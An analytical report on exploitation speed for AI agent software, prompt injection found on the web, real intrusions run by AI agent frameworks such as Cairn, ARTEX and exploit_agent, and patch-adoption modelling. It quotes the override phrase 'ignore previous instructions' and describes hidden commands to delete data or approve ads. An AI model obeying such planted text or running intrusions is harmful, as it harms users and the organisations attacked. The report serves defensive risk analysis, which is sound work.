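CVE-2026-33017 is the quick case. It let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it, with one request and no password. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and within hours the security company Sysdig had set up decoy servers with the flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records what reached them:

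- After 20 hours, four internet addresses began sending the same test request, all within about 35 minutes. Sysdig thinks they were probably one operator using several machines. The request only made the server report which account it was running under.
- Between hours 21 and 24, somebody with custom scripts looked through the servers' files and tried to install further software.
- Shortly before hour 25, an attacker began copying out passwords and keys.

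Nobody had published exploit code, so the attackers had worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable part of the software and explained the flaw.

"Exploited within 20 hours" slightly overstates the evidence in the log, where the first clearly malicious act came between hours 21 and 25. For SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026), a reporter asked Sysdig whether the visitors might have been researchers. Michael Clark, who directs threat research there, was confident that they were not, mainly because they had downloaded additional payloads. That is good evidence about the person with the custom scripts but weaker evidence about the first four addresses, since a researcher surveying the internet for vulnerable servers might send much the same request. Even so, a company that patches once a month would probably not have fixed the flaw within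 25 hours.

Sysdig saw attacks from only six IP addresses in 48 hours. Four probably belonged to one operator, and the other two both sent what they took to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. What they took was worthless because the servers they broke into were decoys. They presumably tried real servers too, but Sysdig cannot tell from its log how many they tried or how often they succeeded.

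Attackers took much longer to exploit CVE-2026-5027. The security company Tenable reported it privately to Langflow's maintainers in January 2026. On 9 June, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that attackers had used it to write what looked like test files onto VulnCheck's decoys. That was about five months after Tenable's report, though the time from public disclosure to attack must have been shorter.

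The Stack (2026) says the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix this flaw, but its article came out in June, only five months after January. It also names 1.9.0 as the fixed version, which SC Media had already given in March as the fix for CVE-2026-33017. If both articles are right about the version, the wait may have been closer to two months. Even so, Tenable and the maintainers knew about the flaw for weeks while users could do nothing about it.

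Two other Langflow flaws suggest a wider range of delays before attack. CVE-2025-3248, an earlier flaw that also let strangers run code without a password, was fixed in April 2025, and CISA listed it as exploited in May. CVE-2025-34291 has a 2025 identifier, but The Stack reports that attackers used it more recently than the March 2026 flaw. If its entry was public by the end of 2025, attackers may have taken at least eleven weeks to exploit it.

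Attackers probably exploited the two Langflow flaws at different speeds partly because one is easier to use. CVE-2026-33017 gives an attacker control at once, whereas CVE-2026-5027 only lets the attacker write files, and gaining control normally takes another step. This difference may be small in practice. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that Langflow ships with its login switched off, so one request without a password can lead to a full takeover. The amount of published detail does not explain much, because Tenable also named the vulnerable part and the mistake in its short description of CVE-2026-5027.

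Attackers may not have needed the newer flaw. If version 1.9.0 fixed both, nearly every server open to CVE-2026-5027 was also open to CVE-2026-33017, which attackers already had working tools to exploit. The exceptions would be servers whose owners had blocked the affected function without updating, as Sysdig had suggested when no patched version was available.

Differences in monitoring may also explain some of the gap. Sysdig built decoys for CVE-2026-33017 within hours of its disclosure, so it would very likely have seen an early attack on them. For CVE-2026-5027, VulnCheck's sighting shows that attackers had started by June, but they could have started in April on servers that nobody monitored.

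### Exploited flaws in AI products

Attackers target many AI products besides Langflow. Garrity counted 28 known exploited vulnerabilities in AI systems in the first half of 2026, about 6% of the 495 that VulnCheck added to its list. Not all of the 28 are in agents, since the category also includes tools for building models, software that spreads work across machines, gateways to AI services and workflow automation.

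VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real machines with vulnerable software. On them it saw attacks using 10 of the 28 exploited AI flaws, and 61 of the 495 exploited flaws across all products. If the 28 are among the 495, as they appear to be, VulnCheck saw attacks using 36% of the exploited AI flaws and 11% of the others. Attackers may favour AI tools because they are easy to find and break into automatically. The difference may also come from VulnCheck's choice of software for its decoys, since a company interested in AI would naturally include many AI tools.

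Garrity also reports that intruders got into the decoys running Langflow through CVE-2026-5027 and another flaw, CVE-2026-0769. They collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and tried to move on to other machines. Apart from the interest in AI accounts, criminals do this on any badly protected server. When Garrity wrote, CISA's list included neither flaw, so a defender who followed only that list would have missed both.

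These 28 flaws are weak evidence about new launches, because the products are of all ages. They do show that attackers now treat AI software as a normal target.

### Prompt injection on the open web

So far, attackers have mostly used ordinary malware and server flaws. Prompt injection is the weakness specific to agents, and it was the danger Willison had in mind when he called OpenClaw the most likely candidate for a disaster on the scale of the Challenger space shuttle. Several teams searched the web in 2025 and 2026 to see whether anyone was attempting prompt injection.

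The largest published count is by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They took 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and searched the pages for 3,963 typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. After removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they had found 15,387 real prompt injections on 11,722 pages. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the Common Crawl pages contained one.

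Most of the cases were not attempts to rob anyone. A case can have more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Apparent purpose | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
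| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

The most common text was an instruction to return random numbers. Many others came from website owners who wanted to keep AI scrapers away, or who asked any AI filling in a form to include a particular word so that they could detect bots. Within the disruption group, 157 cases contained commands, such as one to delete a database. These and the 13 attempts at theft, about 1% of the total, could do serious damage to whoever ran the agent. Counting every case of promotion as harmful would raise the share to about 11%.

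Khodayari and colleagues then tried the texts on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text complied up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, so that the model could identify headings, comments and hidden elements, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Even 0.2% is too high for an agent that has access to a bank account and reads thousands of hostile pages, but at that rate the attacks are far from reliable.

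Google reached similar conclusions in April 2026 from several editions of the same archive. Its threat analysts mostly found pranks, attempts to influence search results, requests that AI agents stay away, and website owners' requests for better summaries. A small number of texts were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. The analysts saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

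Google also found a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be as small as a rise from 25 cases to 33. Two measurements three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend.

Unit 42's March 2026 analysis of Palo Alto Networks' own data is more worrying. The largest group, 28.6% of cases, again tried to make the AI produce irrelevant output. But 14.2% aimed to destroy data, 8.1% to promote malicious sites and 6.2% to trigger payments the user had not approved. Unit 42 gives two figures for attempts to get harmful content past an AI moderator, 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in its chart. The higher figure is more likely to be correct, because it brings the chart's total to almost 100%. With that figure, at least 38% of the cases had a purpose that Unit 42 rates as high or critical in severity.

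The 1% and 38% figures differ largely because of sampling and definitions. A security company's data probably contain more malicious sites than a general web archive does. Unit 42 also grades each text by the harm it would do if an agent obeyed it, regardless of whether any agent would. A hidden line on a website such as "delete your database" counts as critical even if the owner meant it as a joke on scrapers.

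Some of Unit 42's cases, however, are clearly criminal. In December 2025 it reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments, and contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system.

All these searches can miss attacks. They rely heavily on known phrases, as does Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which examines ten verified cases from live pages. A careful attacker would avoid those phrases. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and none of the searches covers private email or shared documents, where a criminal who wants one company's data would have more reason to plant instructions for an agent. The searches show that the open web is not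 yet full of working attacks on agents, but they barely measure targeted attacks.

### The claim that agents are attacked within days

In the quickest cases, ClawHub and CVE-2026-33017, strangers could reach the system with almost no checks, one method worked against many victims, and attackers could reuse tools and habits from earlier crimes. An agent that a company runs on its own servers, with no open marketplace, gives attackers fewer of these advantages. It may still be easy to fool with planted text, but the attacker has to get that text to the right agent and find a way to profit. The speed of the ClawHub attacks is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting how soon the next open marketplace will be attacked, but not for predicting attacks on agents in general.

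The published evidence is also skewed toward well-known agents. OpenClaw was the most talked-about agent of early 2026, so security companies had a strong incentive to study it and publish quickly. An agent that launches with little notice and isn't attacked doesn't get written about. Estimating the share of new agents attacked within a week would require listing all the agents launched in some period, including obscure ones, and monitoring each for the same length of time. The published cases instead start with an attack and look back to the launch.

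Many reports of broken agents also describe demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that any other extension in the user's browser could forge a click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, which would then read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rates the problem as high severity, or critical if the user has let the agent act without asking. However, the attacker must first get a malicious extension into the browser, and the account describes no victims. The accounts of OpenAI's resignation letter demonstration in its own Atlas browser and Aonan Guan's theft of access keys from three coding agents also describe no victims.

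The date of a demonstration depends on when researchers chose to look, how long the vendor asked them to keep quiet and sometimes when a conference took place, so it is better evidence of what researchers were doing than of what attackers were doing. Claude for Chrome was on the market for months before Manifold's publication, but this does not show that it was safe until then. The type of attack can also be uncertain at first. In August, Willison (2026) published an exploit of the coding agent Claude Code and labelled it prompt injection, but added three days later that the label was wrong because the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website. The danger came from the environment in which the agent was working.

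Decoys are better evidence of hostile intent, but they record only attempts. A decoy has the flaw by design, is exposed to the internet, and has no owner who might notice an intruder and shut it down. Attackers who break into one within a day might not get into a typical company's server, which may sit behind a firewall or require a login. But companies with no protection at all are not rare among Langflow's users, if Sherlock is right that people put these tools online for a demonstration and then forget them.

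Attacks can also go undetected, which matters most for prompt injection. A server break-in leaves traces that investigators know how to read, such as a strange process or a connection to a suspicious address. But when an agent follows a planted instruction to forward a contract, it sends the email from the user's own account with the user's permissions, so the log entry looks normal. Unless someone keeps the text the agent read just before, the victim may never learn what happened. Many users could lose data this way without a confirmed attack, so the lack of confirmed attacks on browser agents is weak evidence that they are safe.

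## How soon attackers put new agents to use

Criminals and governments can also use an agent to attack other people. Speed can then mean how fast the agent produces a working attack, or it can mean the lag, which is the time between a capability's release and its first use by attackers. An agent might be able to build an attack within an hour, but criminals might still not use it for months because they haven't heard of it, can't get access or do well enough without it.

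Researchers can measure an agent's speed in a test, but they can learn how long attackers take to start using a new agent only from incidents that somebody notices and makes public. This lag is more useful than speed for planning a staged release because it shows how long everyone else has to prepare.

### Speed in tests

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a known flaw into an attack. It used 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description of the problem and an input that triggers it, though that input might only crash the program. The agent had two hours to get its own code running on the target, and it proved it had succeeded by fetching a secret value it could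 not otherwise access. A second agent then checked that the first had used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, solved 157 of the 898, or 17%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, or 13%. Successful attempts took Mythos Preview 55 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 50 minutes. Among older models, GPT-5.4 solved 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or roughly $260 per working attack once failed attempts are included.

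These totals come from runs with the models' safeguards and the targets' standard defences switched off. One such defence places a program's code and data at random positions in memory, so that an attacker can't predict where they are. Switching the defences on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero. Real targets normally have at least some of them, so 17% is probably too high for a well-configured system. The two-hour limit, however, lowers the success rate. Mythos Preview's failed attempts lasted about 112 minutes on average, so it was often still working when time ran out, and a real attacker can wait longer.

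ExploitGym uses flaws that have already been found, but the security company Irregular also tests whether models can discover unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. The difficulty grades are evidently rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but Astra outperformed Sol in all three grades.

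Breaking into a company usually takes many steps across several machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second and that the network had no active defences.

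The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

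The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with the released product. No security team was watching, though an alert one would have had some chance of noticing an intruder in five hours. A setup error also gave the models a head start. Even allowing for this, the change since April is large. In under eight months, the best result went from 3 successes in 10 on a weakly defended network to 23 in 23 completed runs on a hardened one.

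### Misuse of Claude Code in 2025

Claude Code is the clearest example of a lag, because Anthropic released the agent and could also see how some attackers used it. The company launched it as a preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In November, it reported a second campaign, which it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The agent carried out most of the operation, and people stepped in at a few decision points.

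The lag was at most about six months for the criminal and seven for the state group counting from the preview, or about three and four months counting from general availability. The later date may be the better one to count from, because Anthropic released a stronger generation of models on the same day in May. If the attackers needed those models, the preview's first three months shouldn't count toward the lag. The same problem will recur with other agents, since a developer can replace the model inside a product without launching anything new.

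The state group's campaign also came about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones. Real attackers can choose an easy target, and a person can take over when the agent gets stuck. A model that fails a demanding test may therefore already be useful to them.

### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and the discovery may have prevented this. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* describes the attacker as a well-known cybercrime group and says this was probably not the first zero-day attackers had built with AI.

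By the autumn, attackers were using agents for much more of the work. ITPro reports that in September Google described a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

Several of the later cases involve agent frameworks, which are programs that take a goal in plain language, divide it among several AI agents and let them plan the steps. One of these, Cairn, is an open-source framework meant for penetration testing, in which companies pay someone to attack their own systems. On 10 September, Amazon's security staff found an attacker's copy of Cairn, with its full history of prompts and results, on a server that anyone could open without a login. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover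 apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to these records, the operator had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to gain access.

The operator started the agents on 8 September, and over the next two days most of their attempts failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one target without success. They spent more than six hours on another, trying over 30,000 username and password combinations. Then they reached a server running MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, found a flaw that no public database listed, and took over the machine. The operator later used the same flaw against a second university.

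*Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 11 minutes run from when the agents mapped the application to when they wrote files on the server. That is very fast for finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, but it leaves out the day or so the agents wasted elsewhere. MONAI Label may also have been an unusually easy target, as specialist research software often gets less scrutiny than commercial products. The failures are only mildly reassuring for defenders, because an agent can fail for 16 hours without getting tired and the operator needed only one success.

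The break-in at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which finds flaws and warns the people they affect, was even quicker. An AI agent combined two zero-days in Zammad, a helpdesk program, and gained full control within seconds, according to *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026). It then stole data and moved on to other services. The institute's response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case as "an attack involving AI agents". The reported time covers only the final run, not the hours or months that somebody, or some agent, may have spent finding the two flaws and working out how to combine them.

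Intruder's *CVE-2026-102489* (2026) dates the CVE entry for one of the Zammad flaws to 30 September and its addition to CISA's list to 2 October. The attack took place earlier in September, so the time to exploit is negative. The attackers used the flaw against an older version of Zammad. It could not be exploited in version 7, so this zero-day would have failed against an organisation that had already upgraded for other reasons.

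Google's November report describes a different use of agents. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), a program called exploit_agent watched popular web applications and compared their code before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it with no person involved. Google found the program on an exposed server that also held data from victims. The victims seem to have been mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. The program works on n-days, and Google suspects attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch narrows down where to look.

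ExploitGym is a limited guide to how well such a program would work because its tasks differ in important ways. Wang and colleagues gave their agents an input that triggered the flaw and by default withheld the patch, whereas exploit_agent started from the patch and had to work out the rest. The benchmark also focuses on memory errors in large programs, which are often harder to exploit than flaws in web applications.

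Two flaws in PaperCut's print management software allow a rough comparison of how quickly researchers and criminals built exploits with language models. Attackers first exploited the flaws as zero-days in late August. After disclosure, researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and the attackers behind it had probably also used language models to build their exploits. If so, criminals were at most a few days behind the researchers. But attackers already had an exploit before disclosure, so the four days don't measure how much AI sped them up.

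The shortest interval comes from Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. Probes reached one of Madhavapeddy's servers about ten minutes after a fix for cohttp became public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the wider argument that agents can turn public clues, such as a change in open-source code, into working exploits before most users have a patched release. Ten minutes is very little time for a person to spot the change, understand it and write a test, which suggests the probes were automated. But they don't show whether an attack would have worked, and a researcher could have sent them. Under CISA's rules, a probe alone does not count as exploitation.

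These figures are easy to confuse because each starts and ends with different events:

| Figure | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds (DIVD) | Agent starts its attack | Full control of the server |
| About 10 minutes (cohttp) | Fix becomes public | Probes reach one server |
| About 11 minutes (MONAI Label) | Agents map the application | Agents write files on the server |
| 55 minutes on average (ExploitGym, Mythos Preview) | Agent receives a known flaw | Working attack, successes only |
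| Under 6 hours (credential theft) | Criminal starts planning | Mass theft carried out |
| 4 days (PaperCut) | Disclosure | Large criminal campaign |
| 3 to 7 months (Claude Code) | Preview or general release | Known misuse |

Only the last row measures the lag between release and use by attackers. The others measure how quickly an attack proceeds once someone has a capable agent and has decided to use it, or how quickly attackers respond to a particular flaw. A headline such as "zero-day in 11 minutes" therefore doesn't show how soon after a model's release attackers will start using it.

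### Whether the sceptics are out of date

Two earlier assessments suggest that attackers' use of agents has made little difference. In one, Mandiant judged that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Kutscher added that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. This is compatible with Anthropic's two reports, since a few dozen targets are a small part of a year's intrusions. A breach can also involve both AI and human failure, as when an agent gets in with a password that somebody should have changed.

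Kutscher's view may well still be correct for 2025, but at least some breaches in late 2026 were the direct result of AI. On 30 October 2026, Mandiant and Google's threat analysts published *ARTEX and Friends* (Google, 2026), a guide to defending against intrusions that attackers run with agent frameworks. ARTEX, like Cairn, automates many stages of a break-in. Greig reports that attackers used ARTEX against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, and that Microsoft connected it to Chinese state-backed hackers who attacked ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. Google also saw Cairn in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. In September, the security firm Gambit Security had described criminals using Cairn to break into online retailers.

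Garrity examined whether attackers are especially likely to exploit flaws that people discovered with AI. Of 1,061 such flaws, 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited by mid-2026. VulnCheck saw attacks on its own decoys that used four of the 14. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Garrity compares the 1.3% with the overall rate for the first half of the year and concludes that AI-discovered flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

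The overall figure of 1.4% is an imperfect comparison because it includes many flaws from earlier years. Only about 0.6% of new CVEs were known to have been exploited within 31 days. By that measure, AI-discovered flaws might be about twice as risky, although many of them had been public for longer than a month, which would raise their share. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-discovered flaws could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The data are good evidence against widespread attacks on these flaws, but they are too limited to show that the flaws carry the same risk as others.

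Garrity's count is also weak evidence about attackers who use agents. It covers disclosed flaws credited to AI, mostly reported by researchers who wanted them fixed. If a criminal's agent exploits a flaw that a human researcher reported last year, Garrity's 14 cases would not include the attack. They would also leave out most of exploit_agent's work, because it starts from flaws that others have already found and patched.

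The incidents since September do not overturn Garrity's broader finding that early exploitation held steady in the first half of 2026. The MONAI Label and Zammad flaws would barely change a total of several hundred. A large increase would show up in the counts for the second half of the year, though not fully for some months. Attackers have begun to run break-ins with agents, but nobody has yet shown that this has raised the total number of flaws they exploit quickly.

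### How long the lag is

The Claude Code cases suggest a lag of a few months in 2025. The lag is harder to calculate for the 2026 incidents, because a framework such as Cairn or ARTEX has its own release date, and so does each model connected to it. Riley reports that exploit_agent could call on several models, some commercial and some running on local hardware. To calculate a lag in such a case, an investigator would have to know when the attack took place, which model did the essential work, and when the attacker first had that model.

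Undetected misuse makes the lag look longer than it is, because the known lag runs from release to the earliest misuse that somebody noticed and reported. Suppose ten criminal groups start using a new agent, one every two weeks from week 2 to week 20, and each has a 10% chance of being noticed and reported. About a third of the time, nobody learns of any misuse. Otherwise, the first group noticed is typically the fourth to start, so the lag appears to be eight weeks when it was really two.

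The chance of detection is unknown, but the way these cases surfaced suggests it is low. Amazon learned about the MONAI Label attack because the operator had left a server open to the internet, and Google found exploit_agent on another exposed server. More careful attackers running the same tools would have revealed much less. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaigns because the attackers used its service, which left records it could examine. A developer has no such records when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware. The victim's logs may not help either, because they often don't show whether a person or an agent chose each of the intruder's steps. For now, agent frameworks tend to be noisy, which Google says makes them easier to detect, so the known cases may overrepresent clumsier attackers.

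Publication adds further delay. Amazon's report came out on 20 November, 73 days after the campaign began, and CISA listed the flaw three days later. Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. Anyone who dates misuse by news coverage will therefore overestimate the lag by weeks or months, even when investigators catch the attack almost immediately.

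Averaging the lag across several agents introduces errors in the opposite direction, making the lag look too short. The average leaves out agents that nobody has misused, and recently released agents can have only short lags so far. The second problem also makes recent flaws look faster to exploit in the time-to-exploit figures. There are too few dated cases for an average to mean much in any event. Known misuse of a capable, widely available agent has followed its release within months, but the true first use may have come within weeks, and the evidence does not rule out days.

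The next lag could be much shorter than the one for Claude Code. In 2025, attackers had to work out how to use a coding agent for a break-in, but by late 2026 they had frameworks that already organised the work. Greig reports that the FBI warned in November that ARTEX could turn any large language model into a powerful hacking tool. If that is right, an attacker who gets access to a better model may only need to change a setting and run the same framework. Getting that access and bypassing the model's safeguards may then take longer than learning to use the model.

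## How fast fixes reach users

An attacker who needs two months to exploit a flaw can still break into any system that is unpatched by then. The number of these systems depends on the patch adoption curve, which plots the share of affected systems that have installed a fix against the time since its release.

Analysts usually summarise the curve in a single number, such as the half-life (the time until half of the affected systems have the fix) or the mean time to remediate (the average time a flaw stays unfixed). The two can differ widely. If five out of ten servers get a patch after 2 days, four after 20 days and one after 400, the half-life is 2 days and the mean is 49.

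Most real curves have long tails like this one because owners update in different ways. Machines that update automatically get the fix within days, and companies that test each patch first install it over some weeks. After that, the unpatched systems are mostly machines nobody maintains, devices whose owners don't know what software is inside, and old versions the vendor no longer fixes. A published mean can hide this tail because an average over completed repairs leaves out systems nobody ever patches.

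### Measured curves

The classic internet-wide study concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. About 11% still were two days after disclosure, when the researchers began scanning. That fall implies a half-life of under two days, and at that pace practically no vulnerable site would have been left after two months. But patching levelled off after about two weeks, and about 3% of sites remained vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

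Fixes reached personal computers more slowly. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) used five years of data from 8.4 million computers to follow 1,593 flaws in browsers, document readers and similar programs. When an exploit for a flaw came out, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. Programs that updated themselves were patched faster.

Verizon's 2024 breach report found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and that about 8% were still open after a year. If organisations had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, only 1% would have been open by then.

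The security company Edgescan reports a mean time to remediate of about 63 days for the software sector. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in a model of how AI developers should time their releases. In the model, patch adoption rises in a straight line and is complete after nine weeks, or 63 days. That gives a mean of about 32 days, so users in the model patch about twice as fast as the Edgescan figure implies. A straight line with a mean of 63 days would take 126 days to finish. The Edgescan figure is also an imperfect guide to how quickly users install patches, because remediation can include a company fixing its own code.

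A recent case involving WordPress, the website software, shows how much automatic updates can help. In 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in its core code that let a stranger take over a site without logging in. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that attackers were probing sites and attempting attacks on the evening the patch came out. WordPress forced the update onto many sites. Falcon Internet, a hosting firm, reports that about 18% of the affected sites checked by a security company were still unpatched by mid-August. Forced updates can fail silently, for example when file permissions block them or a host has switched them off.

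The patch was probably a month or so old by then. With a steady decline and a mean of 63 days, the unpatched share would take 108 days to fall to 18%. WordPress users therefore patched much faster, but nearly one site in five was still open to an attack that had begun within hours.

### Combining adoption with time to exploit

If patching times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 63 days, the share of systems still unpatched, and so still open to attack, t days after release is S(t) = exp(−t/63). This distribution assumes that every unpatched system has the same chance of getting the fix on any given day, about 1.6%, however long it has already gone without. The Heartbleed and Verizon figures contradict this assumption, because they show that systems that have gone unpatched for a long time are less likely to get the fix soon.

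The table below compares the exponential curve with two alternatives. The mixed curve describes a made-up population with the same overall mean, in which 80% of systems take a mean of 14 days to patch and 20% take a mean of 259 days. The straight line is the one Landolt and colleagues use, without its weekly steps. Each cell gives the share of systems still unpatched.

| Time since the patch | Exponential | Mixed | Straight line |
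|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 days | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| 30 days | 62% | 27% | 52% |
| 80 days | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| 1 year | 0.3% | 5% | 0% |

The first attackers reached the Langflow decoys after 20 hours. Rapid7's median time to CISA's listing was 5 days for 2025, and VulnCheck's median time to exploit was 80 days for the first half of 2026. On all three curves, an attacker who starts within a day finds nearly everyone unpatched. The curves differ much more for attackers who start after a month or more, so the assumed shape matters most for slow attacks and for old flaws that attackers keep using.

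A patch can be slow to protect people even when the first attack comes late, so a useful measure is total exposure, the average number of days a system stays unpatched while a working attack exists. If the first attack comes a days after the patch is released and systems take m days on average to install it, the exponential curve gives a total exposure of m × exp(−a/m) days.

| First attack after | Exposure, mean of 63 days | Exposure, mean of 31.5 days |
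|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 62 days | 31 days |
| 5 days | 58 days | 27 days |
| 10 days | 54 days | 23 days |
| 80 days | 18 days | 2.5 days |
| 160 days | 5 days | 0.2 days |

If the first attack comes on day 5, exposure is 58 days. Doubling the attacker's delay reduces it to 54 days, while halving the time users take to patch reduces it to 27. Under this formula, halving the patching time always leaves half as much exposure as doubling the attacker's delay. The table also suggests that attackers are already so fast that getting faster would add little exposure. Moving the first attack from day 80 to day 5 more than triples exposure, but moving it from day 5 to the moment of release adds only another 5 days.

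This advantage of faster patching depends on attackers continuing for months. If one criminal attacks every reachable system on a single day and then stops, the harm depends only on the share unpatched that day. On day 5 that share is 92%. Doubling the attacker's delay or halving the mean time to patch would lower it only to 85%. If the attack comes before the patch, users have no fix to install. Mandiant estimates that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the patch, which would leave all users exposed for a week before any of them could install it.

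A small share of systems can also account for most of the exposure. In the mixed population, total exposure after a day-5 attack is about 59 days, almost the same as under the exponential, but the slowest fifth of systems accounts for 87% of it. Halving the patching time of these systems would save about 26 days per system on average across the population, compared with about 5 for halving that of the fast majority. Finding forgotten servers and patching them would therefore reduce exposure more than persuading careful administrators to patch two days sooner.

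### Three kinds of fix for an agent

Adoption curves apply only to software that somebody has to update. When the developer of a hosted agent changes the model or the filters on its own servers, every user gets the change at about the same time. OpenAI delivered its hardened model to all Atlas users this way. Exposure then depends on how long the developer takes to notice and fix the problem. If that takes 10 days, every user is exposed for 10 days, compared with an average of 58 days for the self-installed patch above. Exceptions include business customers that have chosen to keep an older version of the model and flaws in the part of the agent that runs in the user's browser.

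An agent that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw or Langflow, needs an update on each machine. The adoption data apply to these agents, but it is less clear which figures fit best. WordPress is a reasonable comparison for an agent that updates itself, while Verizon's figures are better for one that a company installs on a server and updates by hand. Servers set up for a demonstration and then forgotten, as some Langflow servers are, would be among the last to be updated, if they are updated at all. For agents on public servers, repeated scans could measure adoption directly by counting how many run a fixed version each week. These scans would miss most copies of OpenClaw, which run on personal computers that are not normally reachable from the internet.

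Developers can make attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection, succeed less often, but they can't eliminate them, so users are never fully patched. In the study of planted text on the open web, models complied with as few as 0.2% of the instructions. At that rate, an agent that reads 1,000 hostile pages has an 86% chance of following at least one instruction, if the attempts are independent. Cutting the rate to a tenth would lower the chance to 18%. A hosted agent's users would all get this improvement at once, but the remaining 18% would not shrink over time, and may even grow if attackers adapt to the new model. Repeatedly measuring how often current attacks succeed is therefore more useful here than counting updated machines.

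One product often needs all three kinds of fix. An OpenClaw user who relies on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI may get better resistance to planted text without doing anything, because the provider improves the model. But the flaw that let a web page steal OpenClaw's access token remained on that user's computer until they installed the new version. Someone who looks only at the model's latest test results will overestimate the user's protection.

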